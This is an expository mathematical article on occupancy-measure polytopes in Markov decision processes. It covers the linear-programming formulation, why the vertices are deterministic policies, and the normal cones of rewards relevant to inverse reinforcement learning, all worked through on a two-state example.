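# Occupancy-measure polytopes and piecewise-constant optimal policies in Markov decision processes

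## What are a Markov decision process, a policy and an occupancy measure?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of making decisions in sequence. At each step, a decision maker observes the current state of an environment, picks an action and collects a reward. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The model originated in operations research in the 1950s and now underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error. Solving an MDP means finding a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that yields as much reward as possible over time.

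In a fixed environment, each policy corresponds to a list of numbers giving the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. Together these lists form a polytope, a flat-sided solid like a cube or a pyramid but usually in more dimensions. For any reward, at least one corner of the polytope corresponds to an optimal policy. A small change in the reward usually leaves the same corner optimal, while a larger one can make the optimum jump to a different corner. The optimal policy is therefore a piecewise-constant function of the reward.

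This matters for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate IRL by pointing out that in settings such as autonomous driving nobody knows the reward function in advance and designing one is hard. But if one policy is optimal for a whole region of rewards, someone observing that policy can at most learn which region the reward lies in. In the extreme case of a constant reward, every policy is optimal, so the reward fits any behaviour without explaining it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, accordingly describe the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations before they choose among them. The size of that set depends on how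 the optimal policy varies with the reward.

### States, actions and policies

A finite discounted MDP consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a start distribution μ over states, a discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1, and a reward r(s, a) for each state-action pair. The decision maker wants large rewards. Some papers instead use losses, which the decision maker wants to keep small, and flipping the sign converts between the two.

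An example with two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, stay and go, illustrates most of what follows. Staying keeps the current state and going switches to the other, both with certainty. The start distribution is μ = (1/2, 1/2) and the discount factor is γ = 1/2. Staying gives a reward of u in state 1 and v in state 2, where u and v can be any real numbers, and going gives a reward of 0 in either state.

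A deterministic policy picks one action in each state. There are at most |A|^|S| such policies (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*), so the two-state example has four: stay in both states, go from both, stay in 1 and go from 2, or go from 1 and stay in 2. A randomised policy assigns each action a probability π(a | s) in each state, and there are infinitely many randomised policies. Murphy also states the classical result that every finite MDP has at least one deterministic optimal policy. A randomised policy may also be optimal, but a decision maker who knows the environment and the reward never needs to randomise.

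### Return, value and advantage

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one run of the process:

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Discounting keeps this infinite sum finite and gives early rewards more weight than late ones. In Murphy's illustration with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after fifteen steps and 0.84 after seventeen. The two-state example discounts much more steeply, with γ = 1/2, so a reward three steps away counts for an eighth of its value.

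Murphy also interprets 1−γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. In the two-state example, the interaction can be treated as if a fair coin toss after every step decided whether there would be another, so runs last two steps on average.

Because transitions and policies may be random, the quantity to maximise is the expected return. For a given policy, the value V(s) is the expected return from start state s. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return when the decision maker takes action a once in state s and follows the policy from then on. The advantage is the difference between the two:

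Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action in a state measures how much better or worse it is to take that action once and then follow the policy than to follow the policy from the start. The average of the advantages in a state, weighted by the policy's own action probabilities, is always zero.

The policy "stay in 1, go from 2" collects u at every step from state 1, so V(1) = u(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2u. From state 2 it collects nothing on the first step and then continues from state 1 at half weight, so V(2) = u. When u = v = 1, staying once in state 2 and then resuming the policy gives 1 + ½·V(2) = 3/2, against V(2) = 1, an advantage of +1/2. Going once from state 1 gives 0 + ½·V(2) = 1/2, against V(1) = 2, an advantage of −3/2. The positive advantage in state 2 alone shows that the policy is not optimal for these values of u and v.

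### The reward as a vector

A reward function on a finite MDP is just a table with one number for each state-action pair. Written out in a fixed order, the table becomes a reward vector, a point in a space of |S||A| dimensions. With the order (1 stay, 1 go, 2 stay, 2 go), the reward of the two-state example is

r = (u, 0, v, 0).

Reward space here has four dimensions, but the example's rewards fill a two-dimensional slice of it, so we can plot them with u on one axis and v on the other.

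Some models let the reward depend on the next state as well. Murphy replaces such a reward with its average over the possible next states, weighted by their transition probabilities, which is a function of s and a alone. In a fixed environment, this replacement doesn't change the problem of maximising expected return. The average depends on the transition probabilities, so it would have to be recomputed for a different environment.

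### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair:

d(s, a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), with t = 0, 1, 2, …

The weights (1−γ)γᵗ add up to 1 over all time steps, so the entries of d are nonnegative and also add up to 1. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, describe d as the probability distribution obtained by averaging over time with a geometric distribution. In terms of the coin toss, d(s, a) is the probability that (s, a) is the last pair before the run ends.

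For "stay in 1, go from 2" the calculation fits in a few lines. Step 0 has weight 1/2. With probability 1/2 the run starts in state 1 and the decision maker stays, and with probability 1/2 it starts in state 2 and the decision maker goes. That puts 1/4 on "1 stay" and 1/4 on "2 go". From step 1 onwards every run is in state 1 and stays there, and the remaining weights, 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, add up to 1/2. So "1 stay" receives 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 in total, and

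d = (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4).

A balance condition gives an independent check. Milosevic and Scherf show that a state's occupancy, summed over its actions, equals (1−γ) times its start probability plus γ times the total occupancy of the state-action pairs that lead into it, each weighted by its transition probability. For state 1, this sum is ½·½ + ½·(3/4 + 1/4) = 3/4. For state 2, it is ½·½ = 1/4, because nothing leads into state 2 under this policy. Both values agree with the direct calculation.

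Some authors, including Liu and Li (2026) in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, leave out the factor 1−γ, so their occupancy measures add up to 1/(1−γ) instead of 1. In their convention, the policy above has occupancy (3/2, 0, 0, 1/2). These entries are discounted counts of visits, whereas the entries of d are shares. Multiplying the counts by 1−γ gives d.

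### Expected return as an inner product

The definition pays off because expected return, scaled by 1−γ, is the inner product of the reward vector and the occupancy measure. The proof takes two lines:

(1−γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s, a)

= Σₛ,ₐ r(s, a) · (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) = Σₛ,ₐ r(s, a) d(s, a) = r · d

We write out the expectation in the first line and swap the order of the sums in the second, which is valid because the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. In the example, r · d = (u, 0, v, 0) · (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4) = 3u/4. The values found earlier give the same answer, since the average of 2u and u over the two start states is 3u/2, and half of that is 3u/4.

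The environment and the policy now enter the objective only through d, and the reward enters only through r. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that expected payoff is linear in the occupancy measure but nonlinear in the policy. The two-state example shows the difference. The policy "stay in 1, go from 2" has scaled return 3u/4, and "stay in both" has occupancy (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) and scaled return u/2 + v/2. If the decision maker always stays in state 1 but tosses a fair coin at every visit to state 2 to choose between staying and going, the occupancy is (2/3, 0, 1/6, 1/6). The scaled return is then 2u/3 + v/6, whereas the average of the first two policies' returns is 5u/8 + v/4.

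The asymmetry arises because another toss follows "stay" but not "go", so a fifty-fifty policy ends up closer to "go" than to "stay". Its occupancy still lies on the segment between the occupancies of the two deterministic policies, two thirds of the way towards "go from 2", and its return lies two thirds of the way towards that policy's return. Returns mix in the same proportion as occupancies, but not in the same proportion as action probabilities.

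One can also go back from an occupancy measure to a policy by dividing each entry by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σₐ′ d(s, a′)

For the coin-tossing policy in state 2 this gives (1/6)/(1/3) = 1/2, as it should. The formula fails only for a state that the policy never visits, where the total is zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give all actions equal probability in such a state and say that the choice is arbitrary. Policies that differ only in states they never visit have the same occupancy measure. If every run of the example started in state 1, "stay in both" and "stay in 1, go from 2" would both have occupancy (1, 0, 0, 0), because neither ever reaches state 2. This cannot happen when both start states are equally likely, because the first step alone gives each state an occupancy of (1−γ)/2 = 1/4.

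### Polytopes and linear programs

Goemans (2009), in *Linear Programming and Polyhedral Combinatorics*, defines a halfspace as the set of points x that satisfy one linear inequality a · x ≤ b, and a polytope as a bounded intersection of finitely many halfspaces. For example, the four inequalities 0 ≤ x, x ≤ 1, 0 ≤ y and y ≤ 1 define a square in the plane. Its vertices are the four corners, and its edges are the four sides, each joining two adjacent corners.

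A face of a polytope is the set of all points where some linear function reaches its maximum over the polytope. On the square, the function x + 2y reaches its maximum only at the corner (1, 1), so that corner is a face. The function x reaches its maximum along the whole right-hand edge, so that edge is a face too. The zero function reaches its maximum at every point, so the entire square is also a face. The constant reward from the beginning of this section has the same effect on an MDP, because the entries of d always add up to 1 and every policy therefore has the same return.

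A linear program is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. When those constraints describe a polytope, the problem is manageable because a linear function on a polytope always attains its maximum at a vertex. Any point of a polytope is a weighted average of vertices, and the function's value at that point is the same weighted average of its values at those vertices. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so some vertex does at least as well as the point. If the point is a maximiser, every vertex with positive weight in the average must be one too, because a single lower value would pull the average down. The set of maximisers is therefore always a face of the polytope.

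In an MDP with a fixed environment, the occupancy measures that policies can produce form the occupancy polytope. Kim and colleagues write the search for an optimal policy as maximising r · d over this polytope, where r is the reward vector and d is the occupancy measure. The polytope's vertices correspond to deterministic policies. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) also uses this correspondence for problems with a fixed number of steps.

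## Why is finding the best policy a linear program whose vertices are deterministic policies?

The balance condition used as a check in the worked example gives one linear equation per state. These equations and the requirement that no entry be negative describe the occupancy polytope exactly, because every policy's occupancy measure satisfies them and every solution is the occupancy measure of some policy. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, and counting its equations shows why the vertices correspond to deterministic policies.

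### The flow constraints

Write d(s) for the total occupancy of a state, Σₐ d(s, a). Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derives the balance condition by separating the first time step from all the others. Rescaled so that occupancies add up to 1, the derivation is:

d(s′) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s′)

= (1−γ) μ(s′) + (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ Pr(sₜ₊₁ = s′)

= (1−γ) μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a)

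The first line is the definition. The second separates the t = 0 term, which is the start probability, and renumbers the rest. The third holds because a process in s′ at time t+1 must have come from some state-action pair at time t. The resulting |S| equations are the flow constraints, and each sets a state's occupancy equal to its start mass plus its discounted inflow.

The entries automatically add up to 1, because summing the constraints over all states gives total = (1−γ) + γ · total. The constraints involve the transition probabilities, the start distribution and the discount factor but not the reward, so changing the reward does not change the polytope.

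In the two-state example the constraints are

d(1, stay) + d(1, go) = 1/4 + ½ [d(1, stay) + d(2, go)]

d(2, stay) + d(2, go) = 1/4 + ½ [d(2, stay) + d(1, go)]

Two equations in four unknowns leave two of them free. Take x = d(1, stay) and y = d(2, stay). Solving for the other two gives

d(1, go) = 1/2 − 2x/3 − y/3

d(2, go) = 1/2 − x/3 − 2y/3

Occupancies cannot be negative, so x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, 2x + y ≤ 3/2 and x + 2y ≤ 3/2. These four inequalities define a kite with corners (0, 0), (3/4, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 3/4). Only staying gives a reward, so the scaled return is ux + vy, and finding the best policy means maximising this return over the kite.

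### Every solution comes from a policy

The derivation shows that policies satisfy the constraints. For the converse, suppose that d has no negative entries and satisfies the flow constraints. Define a policy by normalising within each state, π(a | s) = d(s, a)/d(s), and let it act arbitrarily wherever d(s) = 0. Then d(s, a) = d(s) π(a | s) for every pair, and the constraints become

d(s′) = (1−γ) μ(s′) + γ Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

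With π fixed, this is a system of |S| linear equations in the |S| unknowns d(s), and it has only one solution. Subtracting one solution from another cancels the start terms. Because the transition probabilities out of each state sum to 1, the sum of the absolute differences is at most γ times itself, so it must be zero, since γ < 1. The true state occupancies of π solve the same system, so they equal d(s), and multiplying by π(a | s) recovers d.

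The argument also shows that memory does not improve the best achievable expected return. Grand-Clément allows policies that depend on the entire history of states and actions, and the same derivation of the flow constraints applies to them. Normalising the occupancy measure of such a policy gives a policy that depends only on the current state and has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected return under every reward.

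*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* proves that the policies sharing an occupancy measure are exactly those that agree with the policy obtained by normalising it in every visited state, and that they may differ elsewhere. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, who take the constraints and the recovery formula from Puterman's 1994 textbook, call the correspondence between policies and occupancy measures one-to-one, which is true once a convention fixes what policies do in unvisited states.

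### The two programs

The first program has the occupancies as its unknowns:

maximise Σₛ,ₐ r(s, a) d(s, a)

subject to the flow constraints and d(s, a) ≥ 0 for all s and a

Its dual, a companion program that bounds it from above, has one unknown V(s) per state:

minimise (1−γ) Σₛ μ(s) V(s)

subject to V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for all s and a

One identity connects them. Take any numbers V(s), multiply each state's flow constraint by its V(s), add the results and rearrange:

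r · d = (1−γ) Σₛ μ(s) V(s) + Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a) [r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s)]

If V satisfies the dual constraints, none of the brackets is positive, so r · d is at most (1−γ) Σₛ μ(s) V(s). Each feasible V therefore gives a single upper bound on the return of every policy, and the dual problem is to find the smallest such bound.

Some policy reaches that ceiling. Grand-Clément proves that exactly one V* satisfies the Bellman equation,

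V*(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)],

and that V* is the value function of an optimal policy. It clearly satisfies the dual's constraints. A policy that picks a maximising action in each state makes the bracket zero for every pair it uses, so its return equals the ceiling. The two programs have the same optimal value.

With V = V*, the bracket is the advantage of action a over an optimal policy, and it is never positive. A policy is therefore optimal exactly when d(s, a) times this advantage is zero for every state-action pair. This condition, called complementary slackness in linear programming, means that an optimal policy uses only zero-advantage actions in the states it visits. *Robust Reward Design* writes the same condition as constraints in a larger program, so that a designer can choose a reward assuming that another party will respond optimally to it.

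Take u = 2 and v = 1 in the two-state example. Staying in state 1 forever gives V*(1) = 4. In state 2, staying once and then acting optimally gives 1 + ½·2 = 2, and going gives ½·4 = 2, so V*(2) = 2 and both actions have advantage 0. Going from state 1 gives only ½·2 = 1, an advantage of −3. A policy is therefore optimal exactly when it always stays in state 1, whatever it does in state 2. All optimal policies have scaled return ½·(½·4 + ½·2) = 3/2. The identity also gives the loss from suboptimal actions. The policy "go from both" has occupancy ½ on "1 go", so its scaled return is 3/2 − ½·3 = 0.

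Every feasible point of the program over occupancies is the occupancy measure of some policy. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that in the program over values, the optimal value function is the only feasible point that is also the value function of a policy.

Linear programming for MDPs dates from 1960, when d'Epenoux introduced it for discounted rewards. That year, de Ghellinck and Manne found linear programs for long-run average rewards when every policy keeps moving among all the states. Manne illustrated his approach with an inventory-control problem in *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (1960). He thought the link between dynamic programming and linear programming was interesting whether or not it sped up computation. The unknowns in his discussion paper *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models* are the joint probabilities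 of each state and decision, which an occupancy measure records.

### Why the vertices are deterministic policies

A vertex of the polytope has at most |S| positive entries. To see why, recall that a vertex is a point that is not the midpoint of two other points of the polytope, and suppose d has more than |S| positive entries. Each state-action pair contributes one column of |S| coefficients to the flow constraints, and more than |S| such columns cannot be linearly independent. So there is a nonzero vector z, equal to zero wherever d is zero, such that d + tz satisfies all |S| equations for every number t. For a small enough ε > 0, d + εz and d − εz have no negative entries, so both lie in the polytope. Their midpoint is d, so d is not a vertex.

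A vertex has at most |S| positive entries. If its policy visits every state, each of the |S| states has at least one positive entry, and therefore exactly one. The policy then takes a single action in each state, so it is deterministic.

If the policy visits only m states and leaves others unvisited, the count allows more than m positive entries, so it doesn't rule out two actions in one visited state. An unvisited state has no start mass and no inflow, so no pair with positive occupancy leads there. Its equation therefore has zero coefficients for all the pairs in use and can be dropped. Repeating the argument with the remaining m equations gives at most m positive entries for m visited states, again one action each.

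Conversely, the occupancy measure d of any deterministic policy π is a vertex. Suppose d is the midpoint of two points e and f of the polytope. Entries cannot be negative, so e and f are both zero wherever d is zero, and e is therefore positive only for actions that π picks. Normalising e within each state, and using π's action in any state where e is zero, gives π. Since π has only one occupancy measure, e = d, and likewise f = d.

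A linear function over a polytope always reaches its maximum at a vertex, so the theorem gives a second proof that every finite discounted MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. Problems with a fixed number of steps have a similar structure, except that a deterministic policy may choose different actions in the same state at different times. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) shows that, in what it calls the regular case, the vertices match these deterministic policies one to one.

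### Dimension, faces and edges

The polytope has a simpler shape when every state has positive start probability. Each d(s) is then at least (1−γ) μ(s), so every policy visits every state.

The occupancy-measure polytope has dimension |S|(|A|−1), because it is defined by |S| independent equations in |S||A| unknowns. The equations are independent because the columns for any one deterministic policy form an invertible matrix. The nonnegativity constraints don't reduce the dimension further, because the policy that gives all actions equal probability has an occupancy measure with only positive entries, and one can move a little way from it in every direction that the equations permit.

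Two different deterministic policies have their positive entries in different places, so the number of vertices is the full |A|^|S|.

A face corresponds to a list of allowed actions in each state, with at least one per state. Given such a list, let the reward be −1 for every forbidden action and 0 for every allowed one. The maximisers are the occupancy measures that never use a forbidden action, so they form a face. Conversely, by complementary slackness, the maximisers for any reward are the occupancy measures that use only zero-advantage actions, so those actions form the list for that face. The dimension of a face is the sum over states of the number of allowed actions minus one.

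An edge has dimension 1, so exactly one state has two allowed actions and every other state has one. Adjacent vertices are therefore deterministic policies that differ in a single state, and each vertex has |S|(|A|−1) neighbours. With 10 states and 4 actions, the polytope has 30 dimensions and 1,048,576 vertices, but each vertex has only 30 neighbours. The simplex method solves a linear program by moving from vertex to vertex along edges. According to *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning*, doing this in an MDP is the same as improving a policy repeatedly by policy iteration, changing the action in only one state at a time.

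The four vertices of the two-state example are:

| Policy | Occupancy (1 stay, 1 go, 2 stay, 2 go) | Point (x, y) | Scaled return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in both | (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | u/2 + v/2 |
| Stay in 1, go from 2 | (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4) | (3/4, 0) | 3u/4 |
| Go from 1, stay in 2 | (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0) | (0, 3/4) | 3v/4 |
| Go from both | (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The sides of the kite join policies that differ in one state, and the diagonals join policies that differ in both. The midpoint of the diagonal from "stay in both" to "go from both" lies inside the kite, at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). It is the occupancy measure of a policy that stays or goes with equal probability in each state.

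Points on an edge come from randomising in one state only. Let d₁(s) and d₂(s) be the occupancies of that state under the two policies, and put weight b on the first policy's vertex. Normalising gives the probability of the first policy's action:

α = b d₁(s) / [b d₁(s) + (1−b) d₂(s)]

"Stay in both" spends 1/2 of its time in state 2, and "stay in 1, go from 2" spends 1/4 there. A fair coin, α = 1/2, therefore requires b = 1/3. The same difference in time spent in state 2 is why the coin-tossing policy of the previous section lies two thirds of the way towards "go from 2".

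### Policies that miss a state

If a state has zero start probability, some policies may never reach it, and the tidy picture breaks down. Let every run of the two-state example start in state 1. The polytope now has three vertices:

- (1, 0, 0, 0), from both "stay in both" and "stay in 1, go from 2"
- (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0), from "go from 1, stay in 2"
- (0, 2/3, 0, 1/3), from "go from both"

Two of the four deterministic policies differ only in state 2, which neither visits, so they share a vertex and the kite becomes a triangle. The triangle is still two-dimensional because policies that sometimes go from state 1 do visit state 2. If no policy could reach state 2, the entries for that state would be zero for every policy, and the dimension would drop as well.

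An edge can also join the vertices of two policies that differ in more than one state. "Stay in 1, go from 2" and "go from 1, stay in 2" differ in both states, but an edge joins their vertices because the first policy shares its vertex with "stay in both", which differs from the second policy only in state 1. In linear programming, the shared vertex (1, 0, 0, 0) is called degenerate because it has only one positive entry although there are two flow constraints.

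Grand-Clément notes that when every state has positive start probability, a policy that is optimal on average over the start states is optimal from each of them. Without that condition, an optimal policy can choose bad actions in states it never reaches. For example, with u = v = 1 and all runs starting in state 1, "stay in 1, go from 2" is optimal, even though going from state 2 would be a mistake if the process ever got there.

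### Cost constraints

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study problems in which the decision maker must also keep certain expected costs, such as safety costs, below given thresholds. Expected cost, like expected return, is linear in the occupancy measure, so each constraint adds one linear inequality. The feasible set is still a polytope and the problem is still a linear program. But the new inequality can remove old vertices and create others where its boundary crosses an edge, and the policies at these new vertices need not be deterministic.

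Suppose that in the two-state example, with both start states equally likely again, staying in state 1 may take up at most 2/3 of the time, so x ≤ 2/3. This removes the vertex (3/4, 0) and creates two new ones, (2/3, 1/6) and (2/3, 0). The point (2/3, 1/6) belongs to the coin-tossing policy, which always stays in state 1 and stays in state 2 half the time. When u = 3 and v = 1, its scaled return is 3·2/3 + 1/6 = 13/6, and no other policy that respects the limit does as well. The best deterministic policy within the limit, "stay in both", has a scaled return of 2, so the decision maker needs to randomise to get the best return.

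Only limited randomness is needed, though. Adding a slack variable turns each cost inequality into an equation, so with k cost constraints a vertex has at most |S| + k positive entries. If every policy visits every state, the decision maker needs at most k actions in total beyond one per state. With a single cost constraint, randomising between two actions in one state is enough.

### Long-run averages

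Without discounting, a natural objective is the long-run average reward per step, and an occupancy measure then records long-run shares of time. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove the vertex theorem for this case under a unichain assumption, which means that for each fixed rule, the process eventually settles into one set of states wherever it starts. They minimise costs, which changes only the sign of the objective.

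In the long run the start distribution drops out, and the flow constraints say that the occupancy of a state equals its inflow. One of these |S| equations is redundant, but the requirement that shares add up to 1 no longer follows from the rest and takes its place. There are again |S| independent equations, so the count comes out as before. For the other half of the argument, Luo and Pappas take a policy that randomises in one state and cut its run into cycles, each beginning with a visit to that state. Every cycle follows one of two policies, so the overall occupancy is a weighted average of theirs and cannot be a vertex if they differ. Vertices are deterministic policies, adjacent vertices differ in one state, and the mixing formula for edges carries over with long-run state frequencies in place of d₁(s) and d₂(s). (If a process eventually leaves a state for good, that state has zero long-run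 occupancy, and actions there make no difference to the vertex.)

The two-state example violates the unichain assumption because under "stay in both" the process remains wherever it started. The long-run flow constraints reduce to d(1, go) = d(2, go), and the polytope is a triangle with vertices (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2). With equally likely start states, "stay in both" has occupancy (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0), the midpoint of an edge, so a deterministic policy need not correspond to a vertex. Normalising a point in the polytope also may not recover a policy with that occupancy. For example, (9/10, 0, 1/10, 0) satisfies every constraint, but normalising it gives "stay in both", whose occupancy is (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0).

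Part of the theory still holds without the unichain assumption. Luo and Pappas show that the achievable occupancy measures are exactly the weighted averages of those of deterministic policies. A single linear program can also still find an average-optimal policy in any finite MDP, according to *Linear Programming and Markov Decision Chains*.

### Infinitely many states

Counting equations does not work when there are infinitely many of them. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, study general state spaces and processes that eventually enter an absorbing set, where they remain with no further reward. A discounted MDP can be treated as a special case in which the process ends with probability 1−γ after every step. Their occupancy measures give the expected time before absorption, so in the discounted case multiplying them by 1−γ gives shares.

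Faces can also be described without counting. The smallest face containing a given occupancy measure d consists of all solutions of the flow equations that stay below some constant multiple of d. In a finite MDP, these are the solutions that are zero wherever d is zero, so the face is again determined by lists of allowed actions. The extreme points, which play the role of vertices here, again correspond to the deterministic policies. Under the stronger condition that the chance of a long delay before absorption vanishes uniformly over all policies, a mixture of at most k + 1 deterministic policies can match any policy's performance on k reward functions. The decision maker draws one of these policies at random at the start and sticks to it.

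They also claim that any mixture of p + 1 deterministic policies lies in a face of dimension at most p, which is too strong. In the two-state example, the point (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) is a mixture of "stay in both" and "go from both", so p = 1. But the point lies inside the kite, so the smallest face that contains it is the whole two-dimensional kite. Their proof that k + 1 policies suffice does not depend on this claim.

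### The set of value functions

For a fixed reward, one could instead plot each policy's value function, with one coordinate V(s) per state. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* shows that this set is a polytope only in the looser sense of a finite union of ordinary polytopes, and that it may be non-convex or cross itself. Changing the policy in only one state still traces a straight segment, along which no state gains while another loses. But a deterministic policy need not sit at a vertex, and some vertices may come only from stochastic policies. In the two-state example with u = 1 and v = 3, the deterministic policies have value functions (2, 6), (2, 1), (3, 6) and (0, 0), in the order of the table, and all four are vertices. The segment from (2, 6) to (2, 1) crosses the segment from (3, 6) to (0, 0) at (2, 4), so the set consists of two triangles that touch at that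 point. This point is a corner of both triangles, but only policies that stay in state 2 with probability 3/4 reach it. The set is also non-convex, since no policy has the value function (2.5, 3.5), halfway between (2, 1) and (3, 6). Other values of u and v give other shapes, whereas the occupancy polytope is the same kite for all of them.

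## Why does one policy stay optimal across a whole cone of rewards?

The linear program fixes a reward and searches for the best occupancy measure. One can also fix an occupancy measure d and ask which rewards make it optimal. The answer is the normal cone at d:

N(d) = { r : r · d ≥ r · d′ for every d′ in the occupancy polytope }

Each competitor d′ gives one linear inequality on r, with no constant term. If r satisfies the inequality, so does any positive multiple of r, and if two rewards satisfy it, so does their sum. The normal cone is therefore closed under positive scaling and addition, which makes it convex. Closure under scaling means that doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Convexity means that a policy optimal for two rewards is also optimal for every weighted average of them, so it stays optimal as the reward moves in a straight line from one to the other.

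Kim and colleagues define the cone this way. To test directly whether a reward is in it, we have to check that d does at least as well as every other vertex, which could take more than a million comparisons with 10 states and 4 actions. The optimality conditions of the linear program reduce that number to 30.

### An explicit formula

The formula has two ingredients. The first is a vector built from any function η that assigns a number to each state:

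F_η(s, a) = η(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) η(s′)

Adding F_η to a reward is potential shaping. Multiplying each flow constraint by η(s) and summing over the states gives F_η · d′ = (1−γ) Σₛ μ(s) η(s) for every occupancy measure d′. All policies therefore have the same return under F_η.

The second ingredient is a penalty on pairs that d never uses. Let e(s, a) be the reward vector with a 1 at the pair (s, a) and 0 everywhere else. Without regularisation or cost constraints, a theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour says that N(d) consists of exactly the vectors

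r = F_η − Σₛ,ₐ λ(s, a) e(s, a)

where η is arbitrary, every λ(s, a) is at least 0, and λ(s, a) = 0 wherever d(s, a) > 0.

It is easy to see that every such reward makes d optimal. For any competitor d′,

r · d′ = (1−γ) Σₛ μ(s) η(s) − Σₛ,ₐ λ(s, a) d′(s, a)

The first term is the same for every occupancy measure. The second can only lower the return, and it is zero for d because d puts no weight on the penalised pairs.

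For the converse, suppose d is optimal for r, with optimal value function V*. By complementary slackness, the advantage

Adv*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) − V*(s)

is zero wherever d is positive, and it is never positive. Rearranging the equation gives r = F_V* + Adv*, which has the required form with η = V* and λ = −Adv*. The multipliers are the negated advantages.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a more general theorem that also covers regularised objectives, but they assume Slater's condition, a requirement on the feasible set. The linear case doesn't need this assumption because the proof above uses only the Bellman equation and complementary slackness.

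In a problem with one state and two actions, a and b, the shaping vector adds the same number to both rewards. The policy "always b" never uses a, so its cone consists of all rewards formed by starting with two equal entries and lowering the entry for a, which are the rewards with r(b) ≥ r(a).

### Potential shaping, the part common to all cones

The penalties depend on which pairs d uses, but the shaping vectors do not, so every normal cone contains all of them. Following a single run shows why they cannot affect the choice of policy. Suppose each step pays η(current state) − γη(next state). The discounted payments are then

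η(s₀) − γη(s₁) + γη(s₁) − γ²η(s₂) + …

and everything cancels except η(s₀). The decision maker collects η of the start state whatever happens afterwards. F_η is this payment averaged over the possible next states. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it with the opposite sign, so their potential function is −η.

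The shaping vectors form a subspace of dimension |S|, because η has one free value per state and only η = 0 gives F_η = 0. If F_η = 0, then η(s) equals γ times an average of η over next states for every s. At the state where |η| is largest, this gives |η(s)| ≤ γ|η(s)|, so η must be zero everywhere.

Setting η to the same number k in every state gives the constant reward (1−γ)k, so every constant reward, including zero, therefore lies in every cone. Most shaping vectors are not constant. In the two-state example, η = (2, 0) gives the reward (1, 2, 0, −1), with pairs in the order 1 stay, 1 go, 2 stay, 2 go. All four deterministic policies have a scaled return of 1/2 under this reward, even though it is different for each pair.

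When every state has positive start probability, the shaping vectors are the only rewards that lie in all the cones. The policy that gives every action equal probability uses every state-action pair, so by the formula its cone contains only shaping vectors. If no policy can reach some state, the rewards in that state don't affect which policies are optimal, so the intersection of the cones is larger.

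### Advantages and facets

If a deterministic policy π visits every state, then λ in the formula for its cone is zero for the actions π picks, so η satisfies η(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) η(s′) for those actions. The only solution to these equations is π's value function, so η is that function, and −λ(s, a) is the advantage of taking a once and then following π. The reward lies in the cone exactly when no unused action has positive advantage.

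The same criterion works for a randomised policy if we also check the actions it uses. The advantages of these actions average to zero in each state, so if none is positive, all are zero.

A policy's actions in unvisited states affect the advantages but not its occupancy measure. A reward therefore lies in the cone if some choice of actions in those states leaves no action with a positive advantage.

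Skalse and colleagues derive a closely related condition for when rewards share the same optimal actions in every state. Their function Ψ corresponds to η. Actions that are optimal under the original reward must satisfy the equation with Ψ exactly, and all other actions must fall strictly short of it. Unlike the normal cone, this condition doesn't allow unused actions to tie. For a policy that visits every state, it describes the cone's relative interior, which is the cone without its boundary faces.

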